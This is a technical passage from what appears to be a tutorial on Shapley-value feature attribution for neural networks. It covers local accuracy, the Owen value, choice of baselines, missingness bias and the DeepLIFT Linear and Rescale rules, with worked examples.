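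Attributions for the model's output had much the same overall shape in the test data as in the training data, so the error would have been easy to miss. Attributions for the loss revealed it among people who had died. The model treated higher weight as protective, so the inflated weights led it to misclassify many of them. Among survivors, the inflated weights only made the model's correct predictions more confident, so the error stayed hidden.

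### What a fixed total is good for

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 features. No one can read that many scores, but a user can add them up because local accuracy puts them all in the units of the output, with signs. In the dog example, the scores for the dog logit are in logit points and add up to 10. A statement such as "the collar contributed 4 of the 10 points" therefore has a definite meaning, and an auditor can confirm the total by running the network on the photograph and the baseline.

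A raw saliency map has no such scale, because its entries are derivatives, measured in logit points per unit of brightness, and their sum has no particular meaning. If an engineer rewrites the network to accept brightness from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, every derivative becomes 255 times as large, although each photograph's logits and Shapley attributions stay the same.

Plotting attributions can lose their original scale. Chen and colleagues draw their image attributions by adding up the absolute values for the three colour channels. This shows where the large scores are, but a pixel with +0.3 for red and −0.3 for blue appears as 0.6 although its total is zero. Adding up scores for overlapping regions also gives the wrong total, because some pixels count twice. Chen and colleagues had this problem with genes that belong to several biological pathways. Their group rescale rule adds up the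 scores in each group and then corrects for the double counting, with a residual for genes that belong to no group.

But local accuracy is only one equation, and 150,528 scores can satisfy it in infinitely many ways. A map that gave all 10 points to a single pixel in the corner would satisfy it. Large scores can also cancel within a region's total. The −1 for the grass, for example, might be the sum of +6 from one part of the lawn and −7 from another.

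### A region's total and a region's own score

The sum of the pixel scores in a region can differ from the score that the region would get as a single player. In the earlier example of the product $x_1x_2x_3$, each input gets 1/3, so the first two together get 2/3. If we merge those two into one player, the game has two interchangeable players, and each gets 1/2.

The total can also be too small. Suppose the output is 1 if $x_3$ is present along with at least one of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and 0 otherwise. Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are duplicates, like two pixels that show the same edge. Their Shapley values are 1/6 each, for a total of 1/3, but if they are merged into one player, its value is 1/2.

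The simple games from the uniqueness proof explain when the two calculations differ. Each term pays $c_T$ when all the members of a coalition $T$ are present. If $k\ge 1$ of those members lie inside the region, then

$$\text{sum of their scores}=\frac{k}{|T|}\,c_T,\qquad \text{score of the merged player}=\frac{1}{|T|-k+1}\,c_T.$$

These are equal if $k=1$ or if the whole of $T$ lies inside the region. They differ for terms that combine several pixels in the region with at least one outside it. We should expect such terms in an image classifier, where a later layer may respond to an ear only when there is also an eye. The sum of the ear's pixel scores can therefore differ from the score of the ear treated as a single feature, and a report should state which one it gives.

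### Pixels, patches and superpixels

DeepLIFT-SHAP scores individual colour values, and users who want scores for larger features add these up afterwards. Methods that run the network on many coalitions often start with larger features, because 12 regions have only 4,096 coalitions. Square patches are the easiest to define, but their edges cut through objects, so one patch may contain half an ear and some grass. Superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, follow outlines better, but they can split a spotted dog into pieces or join a brown dog to a brown sofa.

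The choice of players also affects the spliced images on which the network runs. A typical coalition of pixels produces a fine speckle of photograph and baseline, whereas using regions makes whole parts of the scene appear or disappear, which looks somewhat more like a real photograph with something covered up. However, regions give a less detailed explanation, since a score for the whole head cannot show whether the eyes or the ears mattered.

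### The Owen value

The Owen value keeps the individual pixels as players but takes account of their groups. It is the Shapley value with one restriction on the random order: the members of a group must arrive together. The groups line up at random, and the members line up at random within their group's place in the queue. Let there be $K$ groups, let player $i$ belong to group $G$, let $T$ be any set of other groups, with $\cup T$ for all their members, and let $S$ be any set of $i$'s fellow members. Counting the permitted orders gives

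$$\phi_i=\sum_{T}\frac{|T|!\,(K-|T|-1)!}{K!}\sum_{S\subseteq G\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|G|-|S|-1)!}{|G|!}\Big[v(\cup T\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(\cup T\cup S)\Big].$$

In the product of three inputs, suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ form one group and $x_3$ another. The input that arrives last gets all the credit. Half the time this is $x_3$, so it gets 1/2, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ get 1/4 each. The group's total now equals its score as a single player. This is true in every game, because the members of a group arrive one after another and together add exactly what the group would have added in one step. But the Owen value loses the symmetry between players in different groups. The three inputs play identical roles in the product, yet $x_3$ gets twice as much as either of the others, only because of the grouping.

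The restriction also reduces computation. If 50 features form two groups, each with five subgroups of five, and the rule applies at both levels, the calculation uses fewer than 10,000 coalitions instead of about $10^{15}$. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list further support for such groupings in June 2025, with a new CoalitionExplainer and an option for Winter values, which extend the Owen value to groups within groups.

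Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, argue that images need the Owen value because two of Shapley's axioms are poorly suited to pixels. They say symmetry is inapplicable because similar-looking pixels in different places activate different filters and so rarely make equal marginal contributions. But the axiom requires equal attributions only for players whose marginal contributions are equal, so it does no harm when pixels' contributions differ.

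Their objection to the dummy axiom is that one pixel in a region may make no difference while its neighbours are present, so every pixel would get a score near zero even though the region matters. That problem belongs to the method that hides one feature at a time, which gives both inputs of 1 OR 1 a score of zero. A pixel is a dummy only if it adds nothing to any coalition, including those that lack its neighbours. If a region changes the output, then adding its pixels one by one must change the output at some step, so at least one of them is not a dummy. Using the Owen value would not remove the dummy axiom, because the Owen value averages marginal contributions and still gives zero to a pixel whose marginal contributions are all zero.

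Zhou and colleagues replace the two axioms with weaker versions for groups and state that only the Owen value satisfies the new list. But the list lacks a condition of symmetry between groups, so other methods can satisfy it too. For example, if every group contains a single pixel, the remaining symmetry condition requires nothing, and a method that adds the pixels in one fixed order satisfies the whole list. Their printed formula also has binomial coefficients where it needs their reciprocals, so with three groups the weights on the sets of other groups add up to 2 instead of 1.

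A better argument for the Owen value is that it makes region totals consistent and breaks up only one group at a time, which avoids most of the speckled images. Its results depend on the choice of groups. Zhou and colleagues propose O-Shap, which finds initial regions by edge detection and merges neighbours that the network scores similarly when everything else is masked. They prove that a region containing a recognisable part of a dog, such as its face, will also be recognisable as a dog. The proof assumes that a merged region's score is the average of its parts' scores, which need not be true of a neural network.

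In tests on ImageNet photographs, O-Shap's maps overlapped best with the outlines of the objects, scoring 0.34 against 0.28 for the method labelled SHAP. On a measure based on bounding boxes, SHAP did better, with 0.61 against 0.47. The SHAP method took about four seconds per image, so it cannot have calculated exact Shapley values for 50,176 pixels, and the comparison is little evidence of what those values would look like. Both measures also give higher scores to maps that cover the object, so a correct map will score badly if the network recognises dogs partly by the grass around them.

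### Checking the sum

Local accuracy is easy to test numerically, and both main libraries provide a check. Captum's convergence delta is the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in the output. On request, DeepLiftShap returns one delta for each pair of input and baseline, so two images and 20 baselines produce 40 deltas. In the shap library, the additivity check is on by default. Its documentation states the property for the average over the background samples, and checking an average is less strict than checking each pair. If the scores are 1 too high against one baseline and 1 too low against another, the average is still correct.

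Computers round numbers, so the gap is rarely exactly zero. tangermeme measured it for a BPNet model with 20 shuffled DNA sequences as baselines:

| Calculation | Size of the gap |
|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit precision on a CPU | at most 0.0000002 |
| Ordinary 32-bit precision on a GPU | 0.000005 to 0.0001 |
| Double precision on either | less than $10^{-15}$ |
| A nonlinear layer treated as linear, 32-bit, CPU | 0.66 to 1.40 |

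The last row comes from the model's profile output and the others from its predicted read count. The function described in tangermeme's *deep lift shap* gives a warning when a gap exceeds 0.001. R Project's *test DeepSHAP* (2023), a test file for an R package, requires a mean squared gap below $10^{-8}$, which means a typical gap below 0.0001.

For a logit that changes by several points, 0.001 is a reasonable limit on the gap in 32-bit arithmetic, and a gap above 0.01 is worth investigating. The limit should be smaller when the output changes less. If a probability changes by only 0.002, a gap of 0.001 is half of that change. When the cause of a gap is unclear, repeating the calculation in double precision will usually reveal it, because rounding errors almost vanish while a gap caused by a mishandled layer remains.

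Some failures of the local accuracy check are false alarms. In March 2025, the shap library's developers fixed one problem caused by tolerances that were too tight and another caused by an integer overflow. The check can also fail because users compare numbers in different units. DataRobot's *SHAP reference* warns that scores may not add up to the prediction when a model converts its direct output to another scale, as when the scores explain a logit but the prediction is a probability. Captum's delta is reliable only for its standard attributions. When tangermeme added a common correction for DNA sequences, Captum reported gaps of 2 to 4 for scores that had been accurate before the correction. Leaving a network in training mode can also make the check fail, because layers such as dropout, which switches off units at random, then behave differently.

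A real failure usually occurs because the library has treated a nonlinear operation as linear. DeepLIFT programs look up each layer in a list of nonlinear types and apply an ordinary derivative to anything not on it. In tangermeme's example, the missing operation was the user's own step for reducing the profile to one number. Registering it brought the gaps back to about 0.0000001. In tangermeme's test of Captum, the same error produced no warning. Captum's current source code handles many more operations, including softmax and multiplication called as plain functions, but its delta remains optional.

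Looking at the attribution map is a poor substitute for checking local accuracy. When tangermeme inserted a strong binding site into a random DNA sequence, the faulty attributions highlighted the site much as the correct ones did, but with larger scores. With a weaker version of the site, the faulty map still showed a clear signal, which disappeared once the layer was registered. The network's predicted profile had at most a slight bump at the site.

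## Choosing the baseline

Local accuracy holds for any baseline, so the scores can add up correctly even when the baseline is a poor choice. When a single baseline is used, the missingness property means that any pixel matching it scores zero, however much the network relies on that pixel. With a black baseline, for example, the pale sand around an ostrich in a photograph can receive a nonzero score, but the bird's pure black feathers cannot. Exact Shapley values and integrated gradients have the same limitation.

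*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) includes a photograph of a killer whale for which integrated gradients, with a black baseline, gave no importance to the black parts of the animal. The paper also describes a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With an all-zero baseline, a patient whose blood sugar is zero gets a score of zero for that feature, although that level would be fatal.

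Every baseline has this blind spot, because nothing that two inputs share can explain a difference between their outputs. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. Against the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets a score of 1/2. Against (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. They consider this dependence on the baseline correct, and see a fault only when researchers don't report the baseline or present their scores as the only possible ones. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) takes the same view after explaining one network with two baselines, and warns that a variable may look important simply because its value is far from the baseline.

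### What zero means to the network

Many image pipelines subtract an average colour from every photograph before the network receives it. If a user then passes the network an array of zeros as a black baseline, the baseline is actually that average colour, because black is represented by negative numbers.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, turned this into a test. They added a constant $m$ to every input and adjusted the biases in the network's first layer to cancel it. If the first layer originally computes $w\cdot x+c$, the adjusted layer computes

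$$w\cdot(x+m)+(c-w\cdot m)=w\cdot x+c.$$

The later layers receive the same numbers as before, so both networks give the same output for the same picture. Their derivatives are also the same. But gradient×input changes, because it multiplies each derivative by the shifted value. The results also change for any method that uses zero as its baseline in both networks.

Suppose a logit rises by 10 for each unit of a pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. A pixel with brightness 0.2 scores 2 against a baseline of zero. If we subtract 0.5 from every input and adjust the network's biases to compensate, the same pixel has the value −0.3 and scores −3. The sign changes because zero now represents mid-grey instead of black. We can avoid this by choosing the baseline as an image and preprocessing it in the same way as the photograph. The shift then cancels out of every difference between the input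 and the baseline, so DeepLIFT-SHAP gives the same scores for both networks.

A zero baseline can also cause trouble outside images. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) explains classifiers whose inputs come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another model's internal activity as a large number of mostly inactive features. About 87% of the input values are zero, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline would have given all of them a score of zero. The paper instead uses the mean of 100 training examples as the baseline for this method. This lets inactive features receive credit, but a single mean baseline has other problems when the classifier is nonlinear.

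### Options for photographs

Each of the usual baselines for images poses a different question and has its own blind spot:

| Baseline | What it compares the photograph with | Pixels it cannot credit |
|---|---|---|
| Black | A completely dark picture | Black ones |
| Mean colour | A flat picture in the average colour | Those close to that colour |
| Blur | The same scene without fine detail | Those in smooth areas |
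| Uniform noise | Random colours | A few, by chance, in each draw |
| Most distant image | Something like a harsh negative | None |
| Training images | Other scenes | Those that happen to match, in each comparison |
| Images of another class | Examples of that class | Those that happen to match, in each comparison |
| Generated image | A version of the photograph altered to fit another class | Those the generator leaves unchanged |

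A black image is easy to reproduce and needs no data. It suits handwritten digits better than photographs, because black is the empty background of a digit. But even with digits, a black baseline gives empty regions a score of zero when they affect the output. Chen and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on DeepSHAP, explained a model that recognises handwritten zeros by comparing each zero with a set of other digits, and found that the empty centre counted as evidence for a zero. In photographs, a black baseline misses the contribution of a black cat's pixels, and a mean-colour baseline has the same problem with a grey elephant.

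Blurring is closer to what people imagine as missing information, but it favours edges and texture because it hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. In *GANMEX*, Shih, Tien and Karnin (2020) explained a classifier that separates apples from oranges, which they expected to depend on colour. A blurred orange keeps its colour, so colour could get little credit with a blurred baseline. The maps mostly highlighted the edges of the fruit, which made it seem that the network relied on shape.

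With a random-noise baseline, no single colour consistently gets too little credit, but in any one draw some pixels do because their baseline values happen to be close to their values in the photograph. Averaging the attributions over many draws removes the speckles this causes. Sturmfels and colleagues also tried adding Gaussian noise to the photograph itself to make the baseline. If the noise is weak, the baseline and the photograph give almost the same output, so there is little difference to divide among the pixels.

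The most distant image sets every colour value to whichever end of its range is further from the photograph's value. Every pixel then differs from the baseline by at least half the range, so none goes without attribution because it matches the baseline. But this baseline is made from the photograph, with dark areas turned white and bright areas turned black. It therefore still contains a lot of information about the scene, which makes it hard to defend as an image from which the scene is absent.

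Training images have natural colours and textures, and using them as baselines lets us ask a question that most people can understand: why does this photograph score higher than photographs in general? But the scenes do not line up, so a pixel in a dog's ear may be compared with sky in one baseline and a car door in the next. Shih and colleagues point out that, because objects appear in different places, the average training image often looks like a uniform colour, and they doubt that averaging over the training set solves the problem. Their attribution maps for apples and oranges with these baselines were noisy and wrongly highlighted the background.

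Sturmfels and colleagues compared several of these options on 1,000 photographs that the image network Inception V4 had classified correctly. They ranked the pixels using integrated gradients with each baseline, then removed the top-ranked pixels and measured the fall in the logit. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. When the test removed a box around the centre of each map, all the baselines did about the same and only slightly better than random maps, perhaps because the main object is usually near the centre of a photograph.

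They did not name a best baseline. Sarpong and Commey cite the article for the advice that a zero baseline is almost always wrong for images and that a blurred or mean image is more appropriate, but the article does not support that ranking. It finds a bias in blurring, and its objection to constant colours applies to a uniform grey image as much as to a black one.

### Average the scores, not the baselines

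With a set of baseline images, one could average the images first and run DeepLIFT once, as the original Deep SHAP did. For a nonlinear function, this can give different scores from running DeepLIFT against each baseline and averaging the results. For example, $f(x)=x^2$ has only one feature, so that feature gets the whole change in the output. With the input $x=2$ and the baselines −1 and 1, the change is 4 − 1 = 3 against either baseline, so the average score is 3. The mean of the two baselines is 0, and the score against it is 4 − 0 = 4.

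A score of 4 correctly answers a question about the baseline 0, but neither of the original baselines has that value. If $\bar b$ is the mean of the baselines in a set $D$, the two methods' totals differ by

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{b\in D}f(b)-f(\bar b),$$

which is 1 in this example. For photographs, $\bar b$ is a greyish blur, and the network's output on it may be far from its average output on real pictures.

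The proof by Chen and colleagues that one should average the scores starts from the value functions. Let $v_b$ be the single-baseline value function for $b$. If absent pixels take their values from a baseline drawn at random from $D$, the value of a coalition is the average over the baselines:

$$v_D(S)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{b\in D}\big[f(x_S,b_{N\setminus S})-f(b)\big]=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{b\in D}v_b(S).$$

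A marginal contribution is a difference between two such averages, which equals the average of the differences. The Shapley value then averages these over all orders of the features. Since it doesn't matter which average comes first,

$$\phi_i(v_D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{b\in D}\phi_i(v_b).$$

This equation is exact for interventional Shapley values. DeepLIFT-SHAP replaces each term on the right with an approximation, so its average approximates those values.

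Averaging over baselines does not always remove the blind spot. In a linear model, the mean baseline gives the same scores as the full set, so a pixel at its average value gets zero however many baselines one uses. In a nonlinear network, such a pixel can get a nonzero score. With $f(x)=x^2$ and the baselines −1 and 1, an input of 0 equals the mean but gets a score of −1.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect on a small convolutional network that correctly classified 75.56% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes. They explained three pictures of dark objects (a plane, a horse and an ostrich), first against one black image and then against 1,000 random training images. Dark pixels were common in these pictures, but they received very little of the total attribution with the black baseline and a large share with the training images. Integrated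 gradients and a sampling method for Shapley values showed the same difference.

Three pictures are enough to illustrate the low scores for dark pixels, because those scores follow from the arithmetic. The experiment is weaker evidence that the scores from 1,000 baselines are right. Chen and colleagues judged those maps more sensible because they highlighted the objects, but a network can recognise an ostrich partly by the sand around it, and an accurate map would then highlight the sand too.

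### Choosing whom to compare with

A set of baselines can also represent a particular group. Chen and colleagues trained a network on American health survey data to predict whether a person would die within 15 years. They first explained its prediction for an older man by comparing him with 1,000 people drawn at random from the training data. Age and sex dominated the explanation because the comparison group included many women and younger people.

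They then used the same model to compare the same man with 1,000 men over 60. Sex no longer mattered, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more, because he was physically active, which is more unusual and, in the model, more protective among older men than in the general population. An epidemiologist would probably find the second explanation more useful, since a 74-year-old's doctor already knows that he is old.

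To choose such groups automatically, Chen and colleagues recommend k-means clustering on a few meaningful features that people cannot change, such as age and sex. The algorithm divides the training data into $k$ groups so that the members lie as close as possible to their group's mean. Each person's baselines then come from the group with the nearest mean. With eight groups, this gave better results than general baselines in a test on the older men. The test replaced features with the average values for older men, so it confirms that the scores explain predictions relative to that narrower group, which may or may not be the comparison a user needs.

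For images, the natural comparison group is often another class. If a network labels a photograph "dog" and the user wants to know why it did not choose "wolf", photographs of wolves make suitable baselines, and the output to explain is the dog logit minus the wolf logit. In the earlier dog example, this margin was 3 on the photograph and 1 on the baseline, which left only 2 points to explain. If the average margin on real wolves is −6, there are 9 points to explain, and they reflect what distinguishes this dog from wolves. Similarly, *FRInGe* (2026) cites work in particle physics where baselines drawn from background events gave more meaningful attributions than a zero baseline. Its own method defines the reference point by the model's predicted probabilities instead of choosing an input directly.

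### Generated baselines

A random wolf differs from the dog in pose, lighting and background as well as species. The ideal baseline for this question would be the same photograph with only the animal's species changed. Shih and colleagues define it as the closest realistic image that belongs to the target class:

$$B_c(x)=\arg\min_{\tilde x\in G_c}\lVert x-\tilde x\rVert,$$

where $G_c$ is the set of realistic images of class $c$. The training set rarely contains anything close. They found that the nearest training image of the target class is usually quite different from the photograph, and that its own features can appear in the attribution map.

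GANMEX creates the baseline image with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Training also rewards the generator for pictures that the classifier assigns to the target class and that stay close to the original. For a baseline to explain why a digit is a zero and not a six, the generator kept the C-shaped stroke that the two digits share, erased the top right corner and closed the lower loop. The classifier is essential to training. When Shih and colleagues left it out, the baselines looked similar but did not change when the classifier's weights did.

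They measured the benefit on images made by pasting objects onto background scenes. If two classes share a scene and differ in the object, the attributions should fall on the object, and if they share the object, the attributions should fall on the scene. The score divides the average size of the attributions in the shared area by their average size in the area that differs, so lower is better and 1 means no preference. For integrated gradients, the results were:

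| Baseline | Only the object differs | Only the scene differs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.711 | 2.440 |
| Nearest training image of the target class | 0.850 | 1.254 |
| Random training images of the target class | 0.610 | 1.074 |
| GANMEX | 0.459 | 1.027 |

The zero baseline did badly when only the scene differed between the classes, with attributions more than twice as large on the shared object as on the scene. GANMEX scored best, but even its attributions were not larger on the scene than on the object. Random images of the target class scored nearly as well as GANMEX and did not require another network.

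The test also favours GANMEX, because any pixel that the generator leaves unchanged gets zero attribution. A good score can therefore reflect how well the generator preserves the shared area as well as what the classifier uses. Shih and colleagues make a similar objection to earlier work that fills in images with a ready-made generator, since the map may then reflect the generator more than the classifier. They also report that GANMEX's quality depends on the number of classes, images per class and image size. It is most promising for problems with a few classes and plenty of data.

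Shih and colleagues argue that subtracting one class's map from another's is no substitute for a baseline from the target class. With a black baseline, the probability of "wolf" may stay close to zero from the black image to the dog, so the map for "wolf" is almost empty. This objection is much weaker for logits, which can change a lot while the probability stays near zero. But explaining the margin between the two classes against a black image still describes how the dog differs from a black image, and a user who asked about wolves may want to know how it differs from a wolf.

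### Masked images unlike any in training

Shapley values depend on the network's outputs for images that are part photograph and part baseline. Combining the two may itself affect the outputs, an effect that Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. When they blacked out 16 × 16 pixel patches of a flatworm photograph, ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black.

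Across many photographs, ResNet-50's predictions likewise shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, when half the patches were missing. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, so the loss of useful information was probably not the main cause. Training the network on images with half their patches blacked out reduced the problem, but attributions for the retrained network do not necessarily describe the original one.

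Vision transformers can handle missing parts of an image more cleanly. They divide an image into patches and represent each one as a token, so one can drop the tokens for the missing patches. The transformer that Jain and colleagues tested kept its original prediction, or switched to a related class, even after large parts of the image were removed. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples of masked photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified but transformers classified correctly after dropping the masked tokens.

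Missingness bias makes explanations depend heavily on the replacement colour. Jain and colleagues ran LIME, which also hides parts of the image, with eight replacement colours and compared the most important regions for every pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed with one another barely more than random ones did.

DeepLIFT-SHAP runs the network only on the whole photograph and on each whole baseline, never on a splice of the two. It therefore avoids the crossword-puzzle effect, in which the network reacts to the splicing itself, but if that reaction is strong, its scores may be far from the network's exact Shapley values. An unnatural baseline can still cause trouble directly. The network may not give a sensible output on a black rectangle, yet the scores must add up to the difference between that output and the output on the photograph. Dropping tokens doesn't solve this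 problem, because DeepLIFT needs a baseline value for every input.

Using real images as baselines makes the model's outputs on the baselines more trustworthy, but a mixture of two real photographs is still unnatural. Baselines that resemble the explained input produce more natural mixtures, which Chen and colleagues suggest is a further advantage of their clusters. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* applies this idea to a simple chaotic system with three variables, drawing its baselines from real states within a fixed distance of the explained state. With a narrower group of baselines, however, the explanation covers only how the input differs from similar inputs, so features that barely vary within the group get little credit.

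### How many baselines are enough

DeepLIFT-SHAP's running time grows in proportion to the number of baselines, so users want the fewest that give stable scores. The number varies widely in published work. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses 40 random training samples to explain networks that detect depression from brain recordings, on the grounds that fewer might give noisy scores and the full training set would take too long. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 baselines for CIFAR-10 and the mortality model, but 100 for a set of credit models. Sturmfels and colleagues drew 500 samples for each map and noted that constant baselines tend to need fewer samples than distributions.

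None of these numbers carries over automatically to another network, but a user can estimate the right one from a trial run. If a region's score has a standard deviation of $s$ across the individual baselines, the average over $K$ random baselines has a standard error of about

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

Suppose a region's score varies across baselines with a standard deviation $s$ of 2 logit points. With 25 baselines, the standard error is 0.4, which is small enough to show that a region with an average score of 4 matters. Showing the same for a region with an average score of 0.3 would require a standard error of 0.1, and so 400 baselines. One should add up the region's pixel scores for each baseline before calculating $s$, because the scores of neighbouring pixels tend to rise and fall together.

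A large standard deviation can also show that the average is misleading. If a region scores +5 against half the baselines and −5 against the rest, its average is zero even though it matters in every comparison. Adding more baselines makes that average more precise, but it remains misleading. It is better to divide the baselines into groups and explain the image against each group.

### A procedure for choosing

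There is little evidence that a better baseline helps people make better decisions. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, asked 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, to review cases using eight kinds of Shapley explanation that differed in how they replaced absent features. None reliably improved accuracy. Compared with the average explanation, a zero baseline reduced the odds that reviewers found the explanation clear by 43%, while drawing each absent feature independently from the data raised those odds by 52%. A mean baseline made reviewers more confident than they were with no explanation, but no more accurate. The study used only tabular data, and results may differ for images. Still, a baseline that makes an explanation look convincing is not necessarily the right one, so it is best to choose the baseline before seeing the attribution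 maps.

1. Write down the question, including the comparison, such as "Why does this photograph get a higher dog logit than other photographs do?"
2. Choose baselines that match it. Random training images suit a general question, images of the rival class suit a question about two classes, and people of similar age and sex suit a question about a patient. Use a single constant image only if it has a clear meaning, as a blank page does for handwriting.
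3. Preprocess the baselines in exactly the same way as the explained input.
4. Run the network on the baselines alone and check that their average output makes sense as a starting point.
5. Calculate the scores for about 50 baselines, estimate the standard errors of the regions that matter, and add baselines until the errors are small enough for the conclusion.
6. Repeat the analysis with another reasonable set, such as training images from a different source, and note which conclusions change.
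7. Report how you chose the baselines, how many you used and their average output. The checklist in Sarpong and Commey's survey also asks for the distribution they came from.

Several signs suggest a bad baseline. The scores may vanish wherever the object matches the baseline's colour, or follow the object's edges when the network ought to be using colour. A faint outline of a baseline image in the scores means that there are too few baselines. The set is also too small if two random halves of it rank the main regions differently. The network may confidently classify the baseline as something absurd, such as a maze, or its outputs on the baseline and the photograph may be so close that there is almost no difference to explain. If the maps for "why not a wolf?" and "why not a cat?" are nearly the same, the baseline probably suits neither question. Shih and colleagues found that maps made with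 zero baselines barely changed with the target class.

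## Computing DeepLIFT-SHAP step by step

Once a user has chosen the output, the features and the baselines, DeepLIFT-SHAP computes the scores as follows:

1. Run the network on the explained input and on one baseline, and store the value of every unit in both runs.
2. Subtract one from the other. A unit with the value $x$ on the input and $x^0$ on the baseline has the difference $\Delta x=x-x^0$.
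3. At every unit, divide its difference among the units that feed it. Dividing each share by the feeding unit's own difference gives a multiplier.
4. Starting from the explained output, combine the multipliers layer by layer until every input feature has a single multiplier to the output.
5. Multiply each feature's multiplier by the feature's difference from the baseline. The product is the feature's score against that baseline.
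6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 for the other baselines and average the scores.

Shrikumar and colleagues write $C_{xy}$ for the share of $\Delta y$ that goes to $x$. Let the $x_i$ be the units of one layer, the $y_j$ those of the next, and $z$ the output. The multiplier and the rule for combining multipliers are then

$$m_{xy}=\frac{C_{xy}}{\Delta x},\qquad m_{x_iz}=\sum_j m_{x_iy_j}\,m_{y_jz}.$$

The second formula has the same form as the chain rule for derivatives, so step 4 takes about as much computation as the backward pass in training. The only real decision is how to divide a unit's difference in step 3.

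### The Linear and Rescale rules

For a weighted sum $y=c+\sum_i w_ix_i$, the constant $c$ is the same in both runs and cancels, which leaves $\Delta y=\sum_i w_i\,\Delta x_i$. The Linear rule gives each input its own term:

$$C_{x_iy}=w_i\,\Delta x_i,\qquad m_{x_iy}=w_i.$$

This covers fully connected layers, convolutions and average pooling.

A nonlinear unit such as a ReLU or a sigmoid usually takes one number and returns another, $y=f(x)$. Its single input must account for the whole change in its output, so the Rescale rule sets

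$$m_{xy}=\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}.$$

If the input to a ReLU rises from −1 to 3, its output rises from 0 to 3, so the multiplier is 3/4, while the derivative at 3 is 1. As $\Delta x$ shrinks, the multiplier approaches the derivative, and programs switch to the derivative when $\Delta x$ is too small to divide by safely. Captum does this below $10^{-10}$ and tangermeme below $10^{-6}$.

### Why every layer has the same total

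With multipliers, the earlier argument for local accuracy becomes a one-line proof. If $\sum_i m_{x_iy_j}\Delta x_i=\Delta y_j$ for every $j$, and the contributions of the $y_j$ add up to $\Delta z$, then

$$\sum_i m_{x_iz}\,\Delta x_i=\sum_j m_{y_jz}\sum_i m_{x_iy_j}\,\Delta x_i=\sum_j m_{y_jz}\,\Delta y_j=\Delta z.$$

The output's multiplier with respect to itself is 1, so the total is correct at the output. Repeating the argument layer by layer back to the input shows that the total is also correct at the pixels. This still holds with skip connections, which carry values past a layer, because the chain rule adds up the contributions along all paths.

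The proof requires each unit to share out its whole difference, but not in any particular way. It also works when the "layers" are separate models. Chen and colleagues simulated a bank that decides on home-equity loans using its own data plus a fraud score and a credit score from two other companies. The bank calculates how much each score contributed to its decision and sends that number to the company that supplied the score, which divides it among its own input features. The applicant gets an explanation in terms of all 22 original features, and no company has to reveal its model, although all three must use the same baselines. In a test that removed each applicant's five most important features, the explanations did about as well as those from the best general-purpose methods, which need access to all three models.

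### A saturated unit

The function $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$ rises until its inputs add up to 1 and then stays flat. For inputs that are not negative, a network can compute it as $y=1-h$, with $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ and $u=1-x_1-x_2$. With the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the calculation is:

| Quantity | Baseline | Input | Difference | Multiplier to $y$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
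| $h$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| $u$ | 1 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Rescale multiplier of the ReLU is −1/−2 = 0.5. Multiplying it by the multiplier of −1 from $h$ to $y$ gives a multiplier of −0.5 for $u$, and multiplying that by each feature's weight of −1 gives a multiplier of 0.5 for each feature.

The derivative of $y$ with respect to either feature is zero at (1, 1), because a small change in one leaves their sum above 1. Setting one feature back to 0 also leaves the output unchanged. The exact Shapley values are 0.5 each, because whichever feature is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. Rescale therefore gives the exact answer here, partly because the example is symmetric and features with equal contributions should receive equal scores.

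### Inputs that cancel, and the RevealCancel rule

Rescale does worse when one input to a unit cancels another. The smaller of two numbers is

$$\min(x_1,x_2)=x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

From the baseline (0, 0) to the input (3, 1), the ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 1. The first feature contributes 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, for a total of 0. The second contributes 1 through the ReLU. Rescale gives all the credit to $x_2$, even though the minimum would be 0 if $x_1$ stayed at its baseline. The exact Shapley values are 0.5 each, because the output rises from 0 to 1 only once both features have changed from their baseline values.

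A small change in the input can also make the scores jump. At (2.9, 3), Rescale assigns 2.9 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$, while at (3.1, 3) it assigns 0 to $x_1$ and 3 to $x_2$. The exact Shapley values change only from 1.45 each to 1.5 each.

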